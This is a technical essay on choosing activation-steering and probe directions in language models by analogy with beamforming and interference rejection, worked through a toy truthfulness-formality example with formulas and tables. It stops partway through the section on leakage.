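# Choosing steering and editing directions in activation space with interference rejection theory

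## Probes, steering vectors and sensor arrays

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally, without changing its trained weights. There are several ways to choose the vector's direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Two of the most common are to use the weights of a trained classifier or the difference between two average activations, and these can give quite different directions for the same concept. The choice affects how much the intended behaviour changes and how much other behaviour changes with it. Signal processing has an older theory, called interference rejection, for the closely related problem of combining many sensors to keep the signal from one source and suppress the others. Engineers use it in radar, sonar and hearing aids, and much of its mathematics also applies to directions inside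 a language model.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model holds a vector of numbers called the activation, h. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes h as a running sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of every block up to that layer. h has 1,600 coordinates in GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, and 8,192 in Llama-3-70B.

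A single coordinate seldom means much by itself, but many concepts correspond to directions that combine several coordinates. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as examples. To detect a concept, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without it and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish them. The classifier's weights form a vector w, and the dot product wᵀh scores any new activation h. A high score means the concept is probably present.

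Steering changes a concept by adding a vector v to the activation h while the model runs, so that every later layer receives h + αv, where α sets the strength. Erasure removes a concept, in the simplest version by subtracting the activation's component along a chosen direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the two operations as complementary tests. If a single direction controls a behaviour, adding it should produce the behaviour and projecting it out should suppress the behaviour.

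*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces this kind of vector arithmetic to word2vec, a 2013 system in which adding and subtracting word vectors solves some analogies, and to image generators, where researchers in 2016 shifted images along a direction for smiles. The Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020 used a separate classifier to push a language model's activations towards a wanted attribute. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a frozen model, though each vector needed its own run of gradient descent.

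Turner and colleagues compute steering vectors without optimisation. Their method, Activation Addition, uses two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". The user runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, subtracts one set from the other, scales the difference and adds it at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but it responded with a declaration of love when the love vector was added. In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

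A vector from one pair of prompts also carries incidental features of those prompts. Contrastive activation addition, introduced by Rimsky and colleagues (some papers cite the same lead author as Panickssery), averages over many contrasting examples. Sadeghi and Becker point out that its steering vector is, up to scale, the mean difference Δμ, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. It has become the usual baseline.

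Steering rarely changes only one thing. Suppose an engineer computes a truthfulness vector from true and false answers, and the true answers happen to be more formal. Adding the vector to the model makes its answers more accurate but also more formal. Leakage measures this side effect, so if truthfulness rises by two units and formality by one, the leakage into formality is 0.5. The example is invented, but inference-time intervention, a 2023 method by Li and colleagues for making models more truthful, is a similar real case. *Steering*, a set of class notes by Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024), reports that the method raised the Alpaca model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 32.5% to 65.1%, and notes a trade-off with helpfulness. Turner and colleagues found that steering the OPT model away from toxic text lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to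 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

### Features that vary together

The truthfulness vector could have picked up tone in two ways. The true answers in the examples may have been more formal than the false ones, so subtracting the averages captured both differences. Or the examples may have been perfectly balanced, but the network stores truthfulness and formality along overlapping directions. We need some notation to distinguish these two cases.

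Let s₁ be the truthfulness of a text and s₂ its formality, with averages s̄₁ and s̄₂ over many texts. Their covariance is

Cov(s₁, s₂) = E[(s₁ − s̄₁)(s₂ − s̄₂)],

where E stands for the average over the texts. It is positive if truthful texts tend to be formal, negative if they tend to be casual, and near zero if the one tells a reader nothing, on a straight-line basis, about the other. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. The same calculation works for the coordinates of h. Doing it for every pair of coordinates yields the covariance matrix Σ, which for GPT-2-XL is a table of 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns.

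Covariance describes how features vary across texts. How they are laid out in the activation is a separate matter, and the simplest description of that is a weighted sum:

h = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_K s_K + ε.

Each sₖ is the value of one concept, and the vector aₖ is that concept's pattern, the shift in the activation when the concept rises by one unit and all the others stay fixed. The last term, ε, is everything else. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, set out this model for brain recordings, where the coordinates are electrodes or small volumes of tissue. They distinguish the pattern from the filter, the direction whose dot product with the data recovers sₖ. Probe weights are a filter. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write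 activations the same way, as two concepts plus noise, and treat the mean difference, Δμ, as the pattern. This is correct only if the other concepts are balanced between the two groups of texts. In the example of the dry true answers they are not balanced, so Δμ is a mixture of the truthfulness and formality patterns.

The sum is a simplification, but this linear model is useful because it makes predictions that experiments can test. Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, use a similar decomposition to edit models that describe images, but they caution that the network does not really factor its activations into independent semantic parts. Fel and colleagues note that some concepts occupy several dimensions or lie along curves.

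A two-coordinate example from Haufe and colleagues shows why a signal's filter and pattern can differ. One electrode records a brain signal s plus a strong heartbeat d, so x₁ = s + d. A second electrode records only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s exactly, so the ideal filter is (1, −1). The pattern of s is (1, 0) because only the first electrode records s, yet the filter gives both electrodes weights of equal size. Haufe and colleagues found the same kind of difference when they simulated 64 channels and trained three classifiers. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, while patterns computed from those weights reached 0.96 or better.

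### Arrays of antennas and microphones

The second electrode plays the same role as extra sensors in an array. If several people are talking in a room with a row of microphones, a voice from the left reaches the left-hand microphone first and the others slightly later. The array's response to that voice is the set of delays and strengths at the microphones, with one entry per microphone. Voices from elsewhere produce different responses. *Distributionally Robust Linearly Constrained Minimum Variance Beamforming Under Steering-Vector Mismatch* (2026) models the signal at the sensors as the sum of each wanted source multiplied by its array response, plus interference and noise. This is the equation for h above, except that it uses complex numbers to represent delays.

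A beamformer multiplies each sensor's output by a weight and adds up the results. In the standard adaptive design, the minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamformer, the engineer chooses the weights that make the output as quiet as possible while letting the target voice through unaltered. Because the target is unaltered, any energy the weights remove must come from interferers or noise. *A Phoneme-Scale Assessment of Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms* (2024), a study of hearing aids, credits the idea to Capon in 1969, and *Hardware-Friendly Plug-and-Play MVDR Beamforming for Microphone Arrays* (2026) applies it to isolating one speaker among several. The heartbeat filter is a small beamformer whose weights pass s at full strength and cancel d.

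The parts of an array therefore line up with the parts of the linear model:

| Sensor array | Language model |
|---|---|
| Output of one sensor | One coordinate of the activation h |
| Waveform of a source | Value of a concept, sₖ |
| Array response to that source | Pattern, aₖ |
| Interferers | Other features that vary across the texts |
| Sensor noise | Remaining variation, ε |
| Beamformer weights | Probe weights, w |
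| Beamformer output | Probe score, wᵀh |

The analogy is weaker in two places. First, an engineer can calculate the array response from the positions of the microphones and the speaker, or else estimate the direction the sound comes from. A language model has no such geometry, so researchers have to estimate each pattern from labelled examples. Second, the interfering voices at neighbouring tables are mostly independent of one another, whereas truthfulness and formality may well rise and fall together in ordinary text. Haufe and colleagues warn that when two sources are correlated, a pattern estimated for one will typically include channels that belong to the other.

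The term "steering vector" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In signal processing, it means the array response, which describes how a source arrives at the sensors. In work on language models, it means a vector added to an activation. Both senses now occur in speech technology. The hearing-aid study uses the term for the vector that points towards the talker, while *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) uses it for a vector added to every frame inside a speech-recognition model. It is safest to say "array response" for the signal-processing sense.

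The two senses of "steering vector" sometimes coincide. If a researcher steers with a mean difference taken from balanced examples, the added vector is an estimate of the pattern, which corresponds to the array response. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead steers with the weights of probes that separate pairs of emotions, rescaled to unit length. In engineering terms, this amounts to transmitting with a receiver's weights.

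### Receiving and transmitting

Some arrays both transmit and receive. Luijten, Chennakeshava and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrasound Signal Processing*, explain that a medical ultrasound probe sends a pulse and records the echoes with the same set of elements. The operator sets delays that concentrate the pulse's energy at a chosen depth, and the processing then has to infer the tissue from noisy recordings of the echoes. The designer has to solve two different problems with the same hardware, because good receiving weights depend on which other sources are active, while good transmitting weights depend on which other receivers are in range.

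Reading a concept from an activation resembles receiving a signal, and steering resembles transmitting one. When a probe reads a concept, the interference comes from other features that vary in the data, and the covariance matrix describes that variation. A steering vector changes the model's computation, so its side effects depend on which features the later layers read from the altered activation, and along which directions. The covariance matrix does not necessarily describe those features or directions.

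Suppose s in the heartbeat example now stands for truthfulness and d for formality. As a filter, (1, −1) recovers truthfulness exactly, and its −1 does no harm because taking a dot product doesn't change the activation. Adding the same vector to the activation raises x₁ by one and lowers x₂ by one. If later layers correctly recover formality as x₂ and truthfulness as x₁ − x₂, truthfulness goes up by two and formality down by one, a leakage of −0.5. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises truthfulness by one and leaves formality unchanged. This arithmetic goes a step beyond the work of Haufe and colleagues, who were concerned with interpreting recordings. It also depends on the assumption about later layers, because if they took formality from x₁ instead, adding the pattern would change formality too.

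Haufe and colleagues warned against using a filter to decide where to intervene. They imagined a surgeon who decides where to cut from a classifier's weights and removes tissue unrelated to the function in question. Evidence from language models is consistent with this warning. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions in three models at a fixed amount of disturbance to unrelated text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

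Steering researchers have mostly reached these ideas without the engineers' vocabulary, and no paper on steering language models appears to cite the beamforming literature directly. The two fields are connected through neuroimaging. Haufe and colleagues remark that a filter built from a known pattern "can be thought of as a beamformer". Sadeghi and Becker cite them for the distinction between filter and pattern, as do Fel and colleagues, who also write of a probe "cancelling the interference" of another concept. Ali and colleagues borrow more openly from signal processing. They use the Wiener filter, the linear filter that estimates a signal from a noisy version of it with the smallest average squared error, to damp the directions in which an image-describing model's activations vary more with hallucination than with truthful content. The row-by-row correspondence between arrays and activations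 follows from the shared equation, not from any of these papers.

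## Computing the candidate directions

All the candidate directions are computed from the same hundreds or thousands of texts, each with a label y and one activation h from a chosen layer. Sadeghi and Becker take h at the last token, which separated their labels better than pooling over all the tokens. Most of the directions require only averages and a covariance matrix.

### A model with two features

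Truthfulness and formality will again serve as the example, this time with numbers small enough to check by hand. Let the activation have two coordinates. The label y₁ is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and y₂ is +1 for a formal text and −1 for a casual one. The patterns are a₁ = (1, 0) for truthfulness and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for formality, so that

h = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 on each axis. Half the texts are true, half are formal, and the two labels have a correlation of 0.5, which means that they agree on three texts out of four. A batch of 1,000 texts then looks like this:

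| Texts | Number | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| True and formal | 375 | (1.6, 0.8) |
| True and casual | 125 | (0.4, −0.8) |
| False and formal | 125 | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| False and casual | 375 | (−1.6, −0.8) |

The two features overlap in both of the possible ways: true texts tend to be formal, and the patterns are only about 53 degrees apart. The covariance matrix over all the texts adds up the variance from each feature, a term for their correlation, and the noise:

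Σ_h = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + 0.5(a₁a₂ᵀ + a₂a₁ᵀ) + 0.1I = [[2.06, 0.88], [0.88, 0.74]],

with each inner bracket giving one row. The numbers are invented, so the results below illustrate the formulas and are not evidence about any real model.

### Averages and regressions

The mean difference takes one subtraction. The 500 true texts have the average activation (1.3, 0.4), the 500 false texts have (−1.3, −0.4), and so Δμ = (2.6, 0.8). It is convenient to work with half of this, m = (1.3, 0.4), because the labels are two units apart and m is therefore the shift per unit of label. In terms of the patterns,

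m = a₁ + 0.5a₂.

The mean difference m contains the whole truthfulness pattern plus half the formality pattern. The factor of one half is the correlation between the labels. If the batch were balanced, with 250 texts in each row of the table, m would equal a₁.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two sources of such correlations in brain data. Two processes may be active together because the brain works that way, or because the experimenter chose stimuli that trigger both. They add that no analysis of the data can tell the two apart. The same problem arises with a set of true and false answers. The true ones might be more formal because true statements usually are, or because whoever wrote the false ones wrote them carelessly.

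A researcher who has labels for formality as well can remove it by regression. The idea is to predict each coordinate of h from all the labels at once, by least squares. If y is the list of labels for a text, the fitted patterns are the columns of

Â = Cov(h, y) Cov(y)⁻¹.

In the example, Cov(h, y₁) is (1.3, 0.4) and Cov(h, y₂) is (1.1, 0.8). Multiplying by the inverse of the label covariance subtracts half the formality column from the truthfulness column and divides the result by 0.75, which gives the true pattern, (1, 0). The table shows why this works. Among formal texts, the true average minus the false average is (1.6, 0.8) − (−0.4, 0.8) = (2, 0), and casual texts give the same difference. Formality doesn't affect either difference because it is constant within each comparison.

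Haufe and colleagues use the term "encoding" for this kind of fit, which predicts the recording from known labels. The standard example is the general linear model of brain imaging. The truthfulness pattern will still include anything that correlates with truthfulness but has no label of its own. The fit also depends on texts in which the labels disagree, and these become scarce as the correlation between the labels rises. At a correlation of 0.98, a batch of 1,000 texts has only ten of them.

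### Probe weights and the whitened direction

A logistic-regression probe models the probability that a text is true as 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀh − b)), and training adjusts w and b step by step to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible.

For one kind of data there is an exact formula for the direction of the final w. Suppose that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that both distributions have the same covariance matrix. This is the within-class covariance Σ_W, the covariance of h among texts with the same label. If the two classes have different covariances, Σ_W is their average, weighted by the share of texts in each class. Under the Gaussian assumption, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

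log p(h | true) − log p(h | false) = ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹h + constant.

The quadratic terms cancel because the covariances are equal, so with enough data logistic regression arrives at w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, the whitened direction. It is called "whitened" because rescaling the activations so that their within-class covariance becomes the identity matrix makes the noise "white", meaning equally strong in every direction. Using the mean difference as a filter in the rescaled coordinates is equivalent to using the whitened direction as a filter on the original activations.

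In the example, truthfulness doesn't vary among the true texts, so the only things left to vary are formality, with variance 0.75, and noise:

Σ_W = 0.75a₂a₂ᵀ + 0.1I = [[0.37, 0.36], [0.36, 0.58]].

The variance is 0.85 along a₂ and 0.10 along the perpendicular direction u = (0.8, −0.6). The half-difference m has a component of 1.10 along a₂ and 0.80 along u. Multiplying m by Σ_W⁻¹ divides each component by the variance in its direction, so 1.10 becomes about 1.3 and 0.80 becomes 8. The result lies mostly along u and is proportional to (0.61, −0.32) in the original coordinates.

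The cosine between this vector and m is about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Their second coordinates have opposite signs, because true texts average higher on that coordinate but the filter gives it a negative weight. With a threshold at zero, the whitened direction misclassifies the truthfulness of about 0.3% of texts, against 8% for the mean difference. Nearly all the mean difference's errors are on true casual texts and false formal ones, whose average scores lie close to the threshold.

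Trained probes can differ from the formula. In the example, the true texts form two clusters rather than a single Gaussian, so the logistic weights would be close to the whitened direction but wouldn't match it exactly. Real activations cause a bigger problem because they often have more coordinates than there are texts. Some plane then separates the two classes perfectly, so making w longer always improves the fit. Sadeghi and Becker point out that such a probe approaches the direction with the widest margin between the classes as the penalty on long weights shrinks to zero. They therefore limit their conclusions to directions with a formula.

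### The minimum-variance beamformer

Capon's beamformer starts from a known pattern a and the covariance matrix R of the sensor outputs. For centred data, the output wᵀh has variance wᵀRw. The engineer looks for the weights that solve

minimise wᵀRw subject to wᵀa = 1.

Without the constraint, the best answer would be w = 0, a beamformer that is perfectly quiet because it's off. To solve the problem, introduce a Lagrange multiplier ν for the constraint and set the derivative of wᵀRw − 2ν(wᵀa − 1) to zero. This gives Rw = νa, so w = νR⁻¹a. Substituting into the constraint gives ν = 1/(aᵀR⁻¹a), and therefore

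w = R⁻¹a / (aᵀR⁻¹a).

The denominator is a single number, so the direction is R⁻¹a.

Chernyakova, Cohen and colleagues (2018) give this solution for ultrasound in *iMAP Beamforming for High Quality High Frame Rate Imaging*. They first delay each element's recording so that an echo from the chosen point appears at the same time in all of them, which makes the pattern a vector of ones. *Prefrontal Theta-Phase Synchronized Brain Stimulation With Real-Time EEG-Triggered TMS* uses the same formula for scalp recordings, where the pattern a describes how strongly a source at one place in the brain appears at each electrode, and R comes from eight minutes of recording at rest.

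The whitened direction solves the same problem. Fisher's criterion for a good discriminant is the ratio

(wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w),

the squared distance between the class averages of the score divided by the variance within the classes. Rescaling w doesn't change this ratio, so we can fix wᵀΔμ = 1. Maximising the ratio then means minimising wᵀΣ_W w, and this is Capon's problem with a = Δμ and R = Σ_W.

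Brain researchers have used this identity for some time. *A spatial LDA beamformer*, a worked example from the Python package posthoc, analyses magnetic brain recordings of a person hearing beeps on the left or the right. It averages the response from 50 to 150 milliseconds after the beep, subtracts the right-hand average from the left-hand one, and passes the difference to a beamformer as its pattern. The example follows *The LDA beamformer*, a 2016 paper by Treder and colleagues. LDA, or linear discriminant analysis, is the usual name for a classifier that uses Fisher's direction. Sadeghi and Becker reach the same formula starting from classification.

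The mean difference Δμ also has a counterpart in beamforming, the older delay-and-sum method, which averages the delayed recordings. Capon's method reduces to delay-and-sum when the interference is equally strong at every ultrasound element and uncorrelated between elements, because its weights are then equal. Similarly, if Σ_W is a multiple of the identity matrix, whitening changes nothing and the best probe is Δμ. Using Δμ as a probe amounts to assuming that Σ_W has this form.

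### Total or within-class covariance

Beamformers usually use the covariance of everything the sensors record, including the target. For example, *Single-trial ERP component analysis using a spatio-temporal LCMV beamformer* (van Vliet, Chumerin and colleagues, 2016) combines a template of the target brain response with the inverse covariance of the entire signal. Fisher's direction uses only the covariance within classes. The choice of covariance doesn't change the whitened direction, because of the constraint in Capon's problem.

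If a share π of the texts is true, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the distance between the two averages:

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

The variance of the probe score therefore splits in the same way:

wᵀΣ_h w = wᵀΣ_W w + π(1 − π)(wᵀΔμ)².

The constraint fixes wᵀΔμ at 1, so the last term is the same for every w that Capon's problem allows. Adding a constant doesn't change which w gives the minimum, so both matrices give the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker express the same fact as an equation in which Σ_hΣ_W⁻¹Δμ is a multiple of Δμ. In the example, both Σ_W⁻¹m and Σ_h⁻¹m are proportional to (0.61, −0.32), though the vector from Σ_W is about 8.8 times longer.

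This argument holds only if the pattern in the constraint is Δμ itself. If the isolated truthfulness pattern a₁ replaces Δμ, the total covariance gives a direction proportional to (0.74, −0.88), and the within-class covariance gives one proportional to (0.58, −0.36). An engineer who estimates a₁ by regression therefore has to choose which covariance to use with it.

### The Wiener filter

For a signal s, the weights of the Wiener filter solve

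minimise E[(s − wᵀh)²].

For centred data, setting the derivative to zero gives Σ_h w = Cov(h, s), and so

w = Σ_h⁻¹Cov(h, s).

Suppose that h = as + n, where n contains all the interference and noise and is uncorrelated with s. Then Cov(h, s) is the pattern a multiplied by the variance σ² of the signal, and w = σ²Σ_h⁻¹a. This is Capon's direction with a different length. As Chernyakova and colleagues write it, following earlier work by Nilsen and Holm, the Wiener weights are Capon's weights multiplied by

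σ² / (σ² + N),

where N is the variance of the interference that Capon's weights let through. If the signal has variance 1 and N is 0.25, the Wiener filter turns the output down to 80%. The estimate is then slightly too small on average, and in exchange it contains less noise. A probe only needs to rank texts or compare them with a threshold, and rescaling the scores and the threshold together leaves its decisions unchanged.

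For a concept label, the signal s is y₁. The covariance of h with a binary label is always proportional to the mean difference, and in the example it is exactly m. The Wiener filter for the label is therefore Σ_h⁻¹m = (0.81, −0.43), which is the same as the whitened direction. Haufe and colleagues likewise show that Fisher's discriminant is an ordinary least-squares regression of the label on the data.

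When formality varies with truthfulness, n is no longer uncorrelated with s, and the choice of pattern matters. If we scale each filter to pass truthfulness with a gain of one, the whitened direction produces a score of y₁ + 0.18y₂ plus noise. It keeps some formality because formal texts are more likely to be true, so formality helps predict the label. Capon's beamformer with the pattern a₁ and the total covariance produces y₁ − 0.35y₂ plus noise. Because the two labels usually agree, subtracting some formality lowers the total variance, and the constraint allows this. The filter therefore misclassifies about 7% of texts even though it uses the correct pattern.

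Neither filter isolates truthfulness. In *Single-Trial Analysis and Classification of ERP Components*, a tutorial on reading brain responses, Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues show that with two sources and no noise, the best filter for a source is its own pattern if the two patterns are at right angles. Otherwise the filter has to be perpendicular to the other source's pattern. In the example, that filter is (0.8, −0.6), which picks up no formality. It misclassifies slightly more texts than the whitened direction, about 0.6%, because it cannot use formality as a clue to truthfulness.

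Which of these is best depends on what the score is for. Van Vliet and colleagues want to use theirs as a measurement, so it must track the response of interest and ignore the others. In their example, a filter mixes two brain responses, one sensitive to how common a word is and the other to font size. A researcher would wrongly conclude that font size affects the first response. A probe trained only for accuracy can mislead in the same way about a language model, since its score may rise with formality alone.

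### From a filter back to a pattern

Haufe and colleagues give a formula that converts a filter into a pattern. Take a probe w with score ŝ = wᵀh, and look for the vector a that best explains the activations in terms of that score:

h = aŝ + ε, with ε uncorrelated with ŝ.

Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Cov(h, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Since ŝ is wᵀh, the left-hand side is Σ_h w, and so

a = Σ_h w / (wᵀΣ_h w).

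The pattern is Σ_h w up to scale. Each entry is the covariance of one coordinate with the probe's score, so a coordinate that only cancels interference has an entry near zero.

Their two-channel example shows this. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel by itself contains no information about the class. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the second channel. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Converting the weights gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

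Converting a single whitened probe gives back the mean difference, up to scale. The probe's weights are proportional to Σ_h⁻¹Δμ, so multiplying them by Σ_h cancels the inverse and leaves Δμ. In the example, Σ_h(0.61, −0.32) = (0.975, 0.3), which is 0.75m and still includes the mean difference's half-portion of formality. Haufe and colleagues say that, in general, a researcher learns no more about where the signal lies from fitting and converting such a classifier than from comparing averages channel by channel.

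Someone who has a trained probe but not its training labels can still use the conversion, because Σ_h can be estimated from unlabelled activations. Haufe and colleagues found in simulations that patterns were much more stable than filters across datasets. They caution that the pattern depends on the quality of the probe, because any noise in the score will also appear in the pattern.

Their formula extends to several probes at once. With the weights in the columns of a matrix W, the patterns are the columns of Σ_h W Σ_ŝ⁻¹, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance of the scores. In the example, this nearly separates truthfulness from formality. Whitened probes for both labels convert to a truthfulness pattern of (1.13, −0.18), which is close to the true (1, 0) but tilted slightly away from formality. The formula overcorrects because the two scores have a correlation of 0.62, while the labels have a correlation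 of 0.5. Regressing h on the labels avoids this problem, so it is the better choice when labels are available.

The conversion works only on filters. Applying it to m, which is already a pattern, gives (3.03, 1.44), which is closer to the formality pattern than m is. Probes trained with a penalty on large weights fall between filters and patterns. Haufe and colleagues show that for ridge regression, a least-squares fit with such a penalty, the converted pattern is the mean difference smoothed by the data covariance.

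### A family from the whitened direction to the mean difference

The whitened direction and the mean difference are the two ends of a continuous family. Sadeghi and Becker define it by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance before inverting it:

w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

which they then scale to unit length. Engineers know this step as diagonal loading, and Chernyakova and colleagues mention it as a way to make Capon's beamformer less sensitive to errors in the covariance. When λ is zero and Σ_W has an inverse, w_λ is the whitened direction. When λ is very large, the identity matrix dominates the sum and w_λ points along Δμ.

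The example shows what happens in between. Whitening divided the component of m along a₂ by 0.85 and the component along u by 0.10. With loading, the divisors become 0.85 + λ and 0.10 + λ. A small λ has a large effect on the small divisor and hardly any on the large one, so the direction first loses its extreme emphasis on u. As λ grows, the two divisors become nearly equal and the components return to their original proportions. Up to scale,

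w_λ ∝ (0.61 + 1.3λ, −0.32 + 0.4λ).

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations, so Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. τ was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. They compared the directions given by 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, along with Δμ itself. In the example, τ is 0.475. Loading the total covariance with the same λ would give the same direction, by the argument about the constraint. But the average variance of the total covariance is 1.4, so if τ were computed from it, λ = τ would give a different direction.

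Blankertz and colleagues had already described the same range of directions for brain recordings. They regularise Fisher's discriminant by shrinking the covariance matrix towards a multiple of the identity, which they describe as "morphing" between a difference pattern and a filter that cancels unrelated brain activity. They chose λ to classify better from limited data, which is a different goal from steering.

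The table lists each direction at unit length, its angle from the true pattern a₁, and the share of texts it would misclassify if used as a probe with a threshold at zero. A negative angle means the direction tilts away from the formality pattern.

| Direction | Formula | Unit vector | Angle from a₁ | Error as a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern from joint regression | a₁ | (1.00, 0.00) | 0° | 2.6% |
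| Mean difference | Δμ | (0.96, 0.29) | 17° | 8.0% |
| Loaded, λ = τ | (Σ_W + τI)⁻¹Δμ | (0.99, −0.10) | −6° | 1.6% |
| Whitened direction | Σ_W⁻¹Δμ | (0.89, −0.46) | −28° | 0.3% |
| Capon's beamformer for a₁ | Σ_h⁻¹a₁ | (0.64, −0.77) | −50° | 7.1% |

The loaded direction is closer to a₁ than the mean difference is, and at λ = 0.8 the family passes through a₁ exactly. This happens because the example has only two dimensions, so a direction that swings from one side of a₁ to the other must cross it. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the family is a single curve and will almost always miss a₁. Adjusting λ changes how strongly the direction avoids variation within the classes, but it can't separate truthfulness from formality in the mean difference. Separating them requires labels for formality or examples in which the two are balanced.

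## Predicting the side effects of a direction

In the two-feature example, the whitened direction reads truthfulness more accurately than any other candidate. That accuracy doesn't determine how well it steers, because side effects depend on what later layers read from the altered activation. Predicting them requires a second model that describes how later layers read activations.

### Steering as transmission

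Suppose that a later layer computes the value of a feature as rᵀh plus a constant. The vector r is the feature's readout. It works like a probe, except that it belongs to the model's own computation and a researcher may not know what it is. Adding δ to the activation changes the feature by

rᵀ(h + δ) − rᵀh = rᵀδ.

The activation h cancels, so the change is the same for every text. If r₁ is the readout for truthfulness and r₂ the readout for formality, then

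leakage into formality = r₂ᵀδ / r₁ᵀδ.

Doubling δ doubles both dot products, so leakage depends only on the direction of δ. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the same quantity, the dot product of a non-target direction f with the shift in the activation. They call this the collateral change along f and average its square over all the non-target features.

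The formula is approximate because later layers are nonlinear. r is more carefully defined as the gradient of the feature's value with respect to h. This gradient can vary between texts and change as the push grows, so predictions from a fixed readout are most reliable for small pushes.

A mobile-phone base station with several antennas has the same problem. To send a signal to one user, it gives each antenna a weight. Every phone in range receives the dot product of those weights with its channel, a vector that describes how each antenna's output reaches that phone. The weights correspond to δ and the channels to readouts. *A Leakage-Based Precoding Scheme for Downlink Multi-User MIMO Channels* (Sadek, Tarighat and Sayed, 2007) defines leakage as the power that a signal meant for one user delivers to all the others. (Precoding means choosing the transmit weights, and MIMO refers to radio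 links with several antennas at each end.) Interference is the power that a user receives from signals meant for others. Leakage is the only concern when adding a single steering vector, but adding several at once also creates interference.

### The direction with the least leakage

Sadek and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the power at the intended user divided by the leaked power plus the noise. Written for steering, their ratio is

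(r₁ᵀδ)² / (Σⱼ(rⱼᵀδ)² + λ‖δ‖²),

where the sum runs over the other features. In a phone network, λ comes from the noise in the receiver. A language model has no equivalent noise, but the term is still useful because any list of readouts will be incomplete. If the missing readouts point in no particular direction, the sum of their squared responses is roughly proportional to ‖δ‖². We can therefore treat λ as an allowance for features that nobody has listed.

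Rescaling δ doesn't change the ratio, so we can fix r₁ᵀδ = 1 and minimise the denominator. The denominator is δᵀMδ, with

M = Σⱼ rⱼrⱼᵀ + λI.

M is a cost matrix: it puts a price on every possible change to the activation. The problem now has the same form as Capon's, with the target's readout in place of the pattern and the cost matrix in place of the covariance. The solution therefore has the same form too:

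δ ∝ (Σⱼ rⱼrⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹r₁.

Including r₁ in the sum does not change the direction, for the same reason that the total and within-class covariances give the same whitened direction.

This is Sadek and colleagues' solution for users with one antenna each, although they didn't apply it to neural networks. *Optimal Multiuser Transmit Beamforming* (Björnson, Bengtsson and Ottersten, 2014) traces the idea back to at least 1995, lists several names for it, including the transmit Wiener filter, and explains its two limits. When λ is very large, the identity matrix dominates M and δ points along r₁, which engineers call matched filtering. This gives the largest change in the target for a push of a given length, but it ignores leakage. As λ approaches zero, δ becomes perpendicular to every other readout, so nothing leaks into the listed features. Engineers call this zero-forcing. In simulations with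 four users, the compromise between the two did at least as well as either at every noise level.

Sadek and colleagues note that zero-forcing requires the base station to have more antennas than all the other users have combined. A steering vector in GPT-2-XL has 1,600 coordinates, so by the same count it can avoid at most 1,599 independent readouts. If later layers read more than that from a single activation, some leakage is unavoidable.

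Even when zero-forcing is possible, it may need a very large push. Suppose the readouts for truthfulness and formality are only 10 degrees apart. The zero-forcing push, which is perpendicular to the formality readout, then has about 17% of the effect on truthfulness of an equally long push along r₁. To get the same effect, it has to be nearly six times as long, and a longer push can also have larger effects on unlisted features.

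Björnson and colleagues also let each user have a separate priority, which multiplies that user's term in the sum. A larger priority makes the other users' signals closer to perpendicular to that user's channel. A developer could likewise give refusing dangerous requests a weight of 100 and formality a weight of 1, accepting some change in tone to protect refusals.

### If later layers decode exactly

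What each candidate does in the example depends on what we assume about the readouts. Suppose first that later layers recover each label with no contamination from the other. The truthfulness readout must then give 1 on the pattern a₁ = (1, 0) and 0 on a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the formality readout must do the reverse. Only one pair of vectors meets these conditions:

r₁ = (1, −0.75) and r₂ = (0, 1.25).

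The mean difference, m = (1.3, 0.4), raises truthfulness by 1.3 − 0.3 = 1 and formality by 0.5, so its leakage is +0.50. The leakage equals the correlation between the labels because m = a₁ + 0.5a₂, and exact decoders recover the coefficients 1 and 0.5.

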